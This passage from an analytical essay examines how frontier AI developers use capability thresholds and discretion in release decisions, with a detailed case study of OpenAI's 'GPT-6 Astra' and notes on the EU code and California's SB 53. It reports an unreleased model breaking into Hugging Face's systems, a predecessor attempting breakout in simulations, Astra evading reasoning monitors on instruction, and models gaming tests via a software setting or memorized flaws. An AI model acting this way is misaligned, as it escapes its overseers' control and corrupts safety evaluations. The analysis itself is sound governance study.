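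Here the ministry hid its departure from the scores by withholding them. In September 2019 it named the 101 towns without publishing the information behind the selection. It later said that it hadn't wanted to raise hopes in the other towns or distort their behaviour before a further round of funding, though it had not yet decided how that round would work. The Public Accounts Committee called this justification weak and unconvincing. The ministry also told the press that the National Audit Office had found the process "robust", which the auditors hadn't said.

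In July 2020 the auditors published every town's scores on each criterion. Readers could then see that ministers had chosen Cheadle, which had the seventh-lowest total of the 541 towns, but not Stockport, which was in the same borough and had scored much higher. Ministers had to explain only the towns they chose, so readers still couldn't see why they had preferred Cheadle to Stockport. A rule also requiring ministers to explain why they passed over a higher-scoring neighbour would have made them say what Cheadle offered that Stockport didn't.

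## Thresholds and discretion in AI release decisions

Officials scored the Australian grant applications and the English towns, but the companies that build the most capable AI models seldom produce a total score that could be compared with their release decisions. Their frontier safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds instead. A model that reaches a threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, however useful it is.

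With a threshold rule, nobody has to say how much user benefit would justify a given risk of catastrophe. But people still have to decide which tests show that a model has reached a threshold, how much effort to put into drawing out its abilities, how bad a harm must be to count, and when safeguards are good enough.

### From evaluation to sign-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards during development too. The decision has four steps:

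1. Staff run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a result that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may be High or Critical.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It uses "holistic judgment" and can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies.
3. If the model has crossed it, the group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.
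4. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Only the comparison of each test result with its indicative threshold is mechanical.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked in a similar way until February 2026, when version 3 replaced it. The thresholds now mainly support recommendations for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, a developer whose model reaches a threshold should make a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. For its own models, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, which internal experts draft and other staff criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and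 release. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

Anthropic has to explain in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It therefore openly makes the trade-off that a pure threshold rule avoids. This is more candid than calling safeguards "sufficient" without saying what they have to achieve, but it also constrains the company less, because the policy doesn't specify how much benefit would justify how much risk.

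Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company has to make a case that its safeguards are adequate before the general release of a model that has reached one. An "appropriate governance function" judges that case, so outsiders don't know who signs off.

### How bad, and how likely

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would be a catastrophe under California law but not a severe harm under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention. Anthropic gives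 no figure, and describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence.

A definition of severe harm doesn't tell anyone how much risk a company will accept, because that also depends on probability. A developer could set a limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that misuse of its models kills 1,000 people, and compare it with an estimate from a step-by-step model like the one used earlier for blackouts. Stelling and colleagues looked for such limits in twelve companies' frameworks, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining them. They point out that a company without an explicit limit sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. When it declares those safeguards sufficient, readers can't tell whether it has accepted a 1 in 100 chance of disaster or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

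### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It was the first model the company had rated Critical, in this case for cybersecurity, and OpenAI published an unusual amount about how it reached its decision. Much of this is in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out with the model and covers its tests and safeguards.

One way for a model to be Critical in cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no advice. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. In less than 12 hours, it also found a way to take over a well-protected operating system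 from an ordinary user account.

The security firm Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI had wanted to avoid the Critical label, it could have cited this result and argued that a browser and an operating system aren't "many" systems. OpenAI applied the label anyway, using its discretion to reach the stricter finding.

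OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology partly because of four tests of laboratory knowledge. One of them has 60 multiple-choice questions and an indicative threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had declined to answer many questions fully because of its safety training. OpenAI counted those questions as correct, which raised the score to 90 percent.

These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions when calculating scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Astra is below the threshold if refusals count as wrong, and above it under either of the other methods. OpenAI chose the most cautious method. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests with that method and on two without it. The framework doesn't say how many tests a model must pass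 to be rated High, so the group also had to decide how to combine them.

**Thresholds for the Critical biology tests.** OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction to find out whether Astra could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen. Astra didn't reach the indicative threshold on any of them.

| What the model had to predict | Threshold | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package DNA | 0.60 | 0.53 |
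| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter different mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI says it is difficult to set thresholds for the last three tests. It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the last test. It based the threshold for the first test on guidance from experts inside and outside the company. Both Astra and its predecessor would have exceeded a threshold of 0.52 on that test. The system card doesn't explain why 0.60 is the point at which a model becomes dangerous, so readers have to trust the experts' judgment.

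Three of these tests were new, and OpenAI was retiring two older ones. OpenAI says it had started work on the replacements before it tested Astra, which eases the concern that it changed tests just before a release to get a convenient answer. It also published Astra's results on the old tests. Astra scored 0 percent on one, against a threshold of 30 percent, and 11 percent on the other, against a threshold of 90 percent, so the replacement didn't change the finding. OpenAI gave good reasons for the change. In one of the old tests, for instance, some versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many answers were correct.

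**Whether the safeguards were sufficient.** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), up from 59 percent for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has filters that block dangerous requests and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. But the statement doesn't estimate how often an attacker could get past all these layers together, or specify what rate would be too high. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that the framework didn't specify how confident OpenAI needed to be in its safeguards, and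 so didn't commit the company to much.

OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra might attack other systems without anyone asking it to. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently done this during a test, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a simulation based on that incident, Astra's predecessor tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

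However, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI uses automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and Astra could sometimes evade them when testers told it to. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning could contain 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for its predecessor. The institute didn't test whether Astra could evade monitors, and it couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

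Astra had therefore improved on one safety criterion and become worse on another, and OpenAI judged it safe enough overall. Weights are meant to express this kind of trade-off, but OpenAI doesn't say how much good behaviour in tests makes up for a loss of monitoring. The two criteria also affect each other. OpenAI acknowledges that its behaviour tests are less informative if a model notices it is being tested, and the less the model's reasoning reveals, the harder it is to know whether it has noticed.

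**Benefits to users.** The framework has no step for weighing benefits against risks, but benefits still influence the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It said its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for people who defend computer systems. Whoever later relaxes those safeguards will have to decide how much extra risk of misuse to accept in exchange for less inconvenience, and that trade-off is a value weight.

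*Path to Astra* states that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't name the people who recommended or approved the release, report whether anyone disagreed, or estimate the remaining risk. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses these risks. OpenAI denies this.

### Whether the rule to halt applied

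OpenAI's framework says to halt further development of a model that is Critical in cybersecurity until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Its actions in 2026 show how much even a firm-sounding rule can depend on interpretation.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused only the internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. In a single statement on September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The statement used the 2025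 definition of Critical and didn't mention a new version of the framework.

OpenAI could argue that it followed the rule, because "cannot rule out" isn't a finding and the September statement does describe what the safeguards must achieve, such as robustly preventing criminals from using Astra to attack hardened systems. The company also accepted delays, pausing some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and not restarting a large training run until August 28. But a critic could reply that "robustly" isn't a measurable standard, and that a company that can't rule out a Critical model should act as if it has one. The framework doesn't settle this disagreement. Because OpenAI announced both conclusions on the same day, it never had to say publicly that it had a Critical model without sufficient safeguards.

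### When companies change the thresholds

Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research twice since version 3.0, in April and July 2026. The threshold can be reached if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation. If AI capabilities normally grow ninefold in a year by some measure, twice as fast means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

The July revision settled how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose that, without AI, growth would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year, which is half the normal pace because 3 × 3 = 9. If AI tools bring it back to ninefold, they have doubled the pace research would otherwise have had. Under the July version, this doesn't reach the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant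 to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend may well stay steady. That makes sense for predicting the pace of progress, but less sense for deciding how well to protect a model from theft, because a thief would get the same powerful research tool whether or not overall progress had sped up.

The definition also affects when outside review is required. Anthropic must have outsiders review a risk report if it covers a model above this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A higher threshold therefore postpones compulsory review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time.

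OpenAI sets a different threshold for AI research. One of its two definitions of Critical requires a new generation of models to arrive in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace to last for several months. The two companies measure progress differently, so fivefold and twofold aren't directly comparable, but neither company has shown that danger begins at its figure.

Anthropic publishes its changes with dates and reasons. In May 2025, it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect models from sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat in question involved large numbers of users, who were more likely to get dangerous help by jailbreaking a model than by stealing one. Stelling and colleagues found that some other companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification. They say that without a list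 of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

A list of changes would be more useful if the company also stated whether any current or planned model would fall on the other side of the threshold under the old definition. If none would, the company probably didn't move the threshold to let a particular model through. OpenAI did something similar when it published Astra's results on the tests it was retiring.

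Some frameworks also let a developer weaken its safeguards in response to competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer. Suppose three companies each block 99 percent of misuse attempts, and one drops to 90 percent. The other two could drop to 91 percent and still be more protective, and each could argue that its own change added little risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards tied to competitors could weaken collectively in this way.

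### Why developers want discretion

Developers have good reasons not to let test scores decide releases automatically. Astra scored 100 percent on one test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thinks the score may be too high. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended flaw, so it used another old flaw it had memorized. OpenAI then built a version of the test with 20 flaws made public too recently to be in Astra's training data. Knowing that a model has seen the answers is a reason to distrust its score, just as knowing about Professor Glotz's broken leg is a reason to distrust the formula's prediction.

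Anthropic used similar arguments in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. It said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too strict, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a sixfold buffer between its models' abilities and the thresholds, because the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. In 2026 it added that specific lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid.

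These are strong arguments for changing the tests used to predict what a model can do, but much weaker arguments against stating how much risk is acceptable, which is a value judgment and doesn't depend on which test is best. A company could commit to a maximum chance of disaster and keep improving how it estimates the actual chance. If the estimates are poor, it should leave a larger margin for error.

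Anthropic's other main reason is that a company which pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. This reason does concern values, so better tests wouldn't settle it. The company could still publish both the risk it is accepting now and the risk it would consider acceptable if everyone cooperated. Its policy goes some way towards this by requiring the company to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

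The people with discretion over a release usually run the company that profits from it. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk. About once a year, Anthropic also pays for an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't examine whether its decisions were right.

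### What the law adds

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing commits them to setting criteria for accepting each severe risk they identify. These criteria are usually measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and developers have to justify using them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin in case their tests have missed some of the model's abilities, the model improves later, or the safeguards work less well than expected. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

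The code doesn't set the size of the margin, which can determine whether a company acts. Astra scored 0.528 on the virus shell test, 12 percent below the threshold of 0.600. That score would lead the company to act with a 15 percent margin, which lowers the cutoff to 0.510, but not with a 10 percent margin, which lowers it to 0.540. A company that chose the margin after seeing the score could get either result, so it should choose the margin first.

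California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. If they make a significant change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which should make unexplained changes rarer. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A prosecutor could check whether a company published a report on time, but would struggle to prove that its safeguards did not "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

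A fine of $1 million is also small for a company that can afford to train such models, and the publicity and legal proceedings would probably cost it more. The law may also apply mainly to documents other than the well-known frameworks. Anthropic deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) likewise announced a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. It has a section on deciding whether risks are acceptable, and it sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. A company that broke a promise made only in its voluntary framework might argue that the law doesn't cover that promise.

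Penalties for breaking promises also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to blocking 99 percent of misuse attempts can be penalized for blocking only 97 percent, while one that promises "appropriate" safeguards is unlikely to be penalized. The EU code reduces this incentive by requiring measurable criteria, but it lets each company propose its own. A regulator could go further by setting the maximum acceptable risk itself and leaving developers to choose the tests and safeguards. Elected governments would then have to defend the value judgment about how much risk is acceptable, leaving developers to defend their predictions that their models will stay within that limit.
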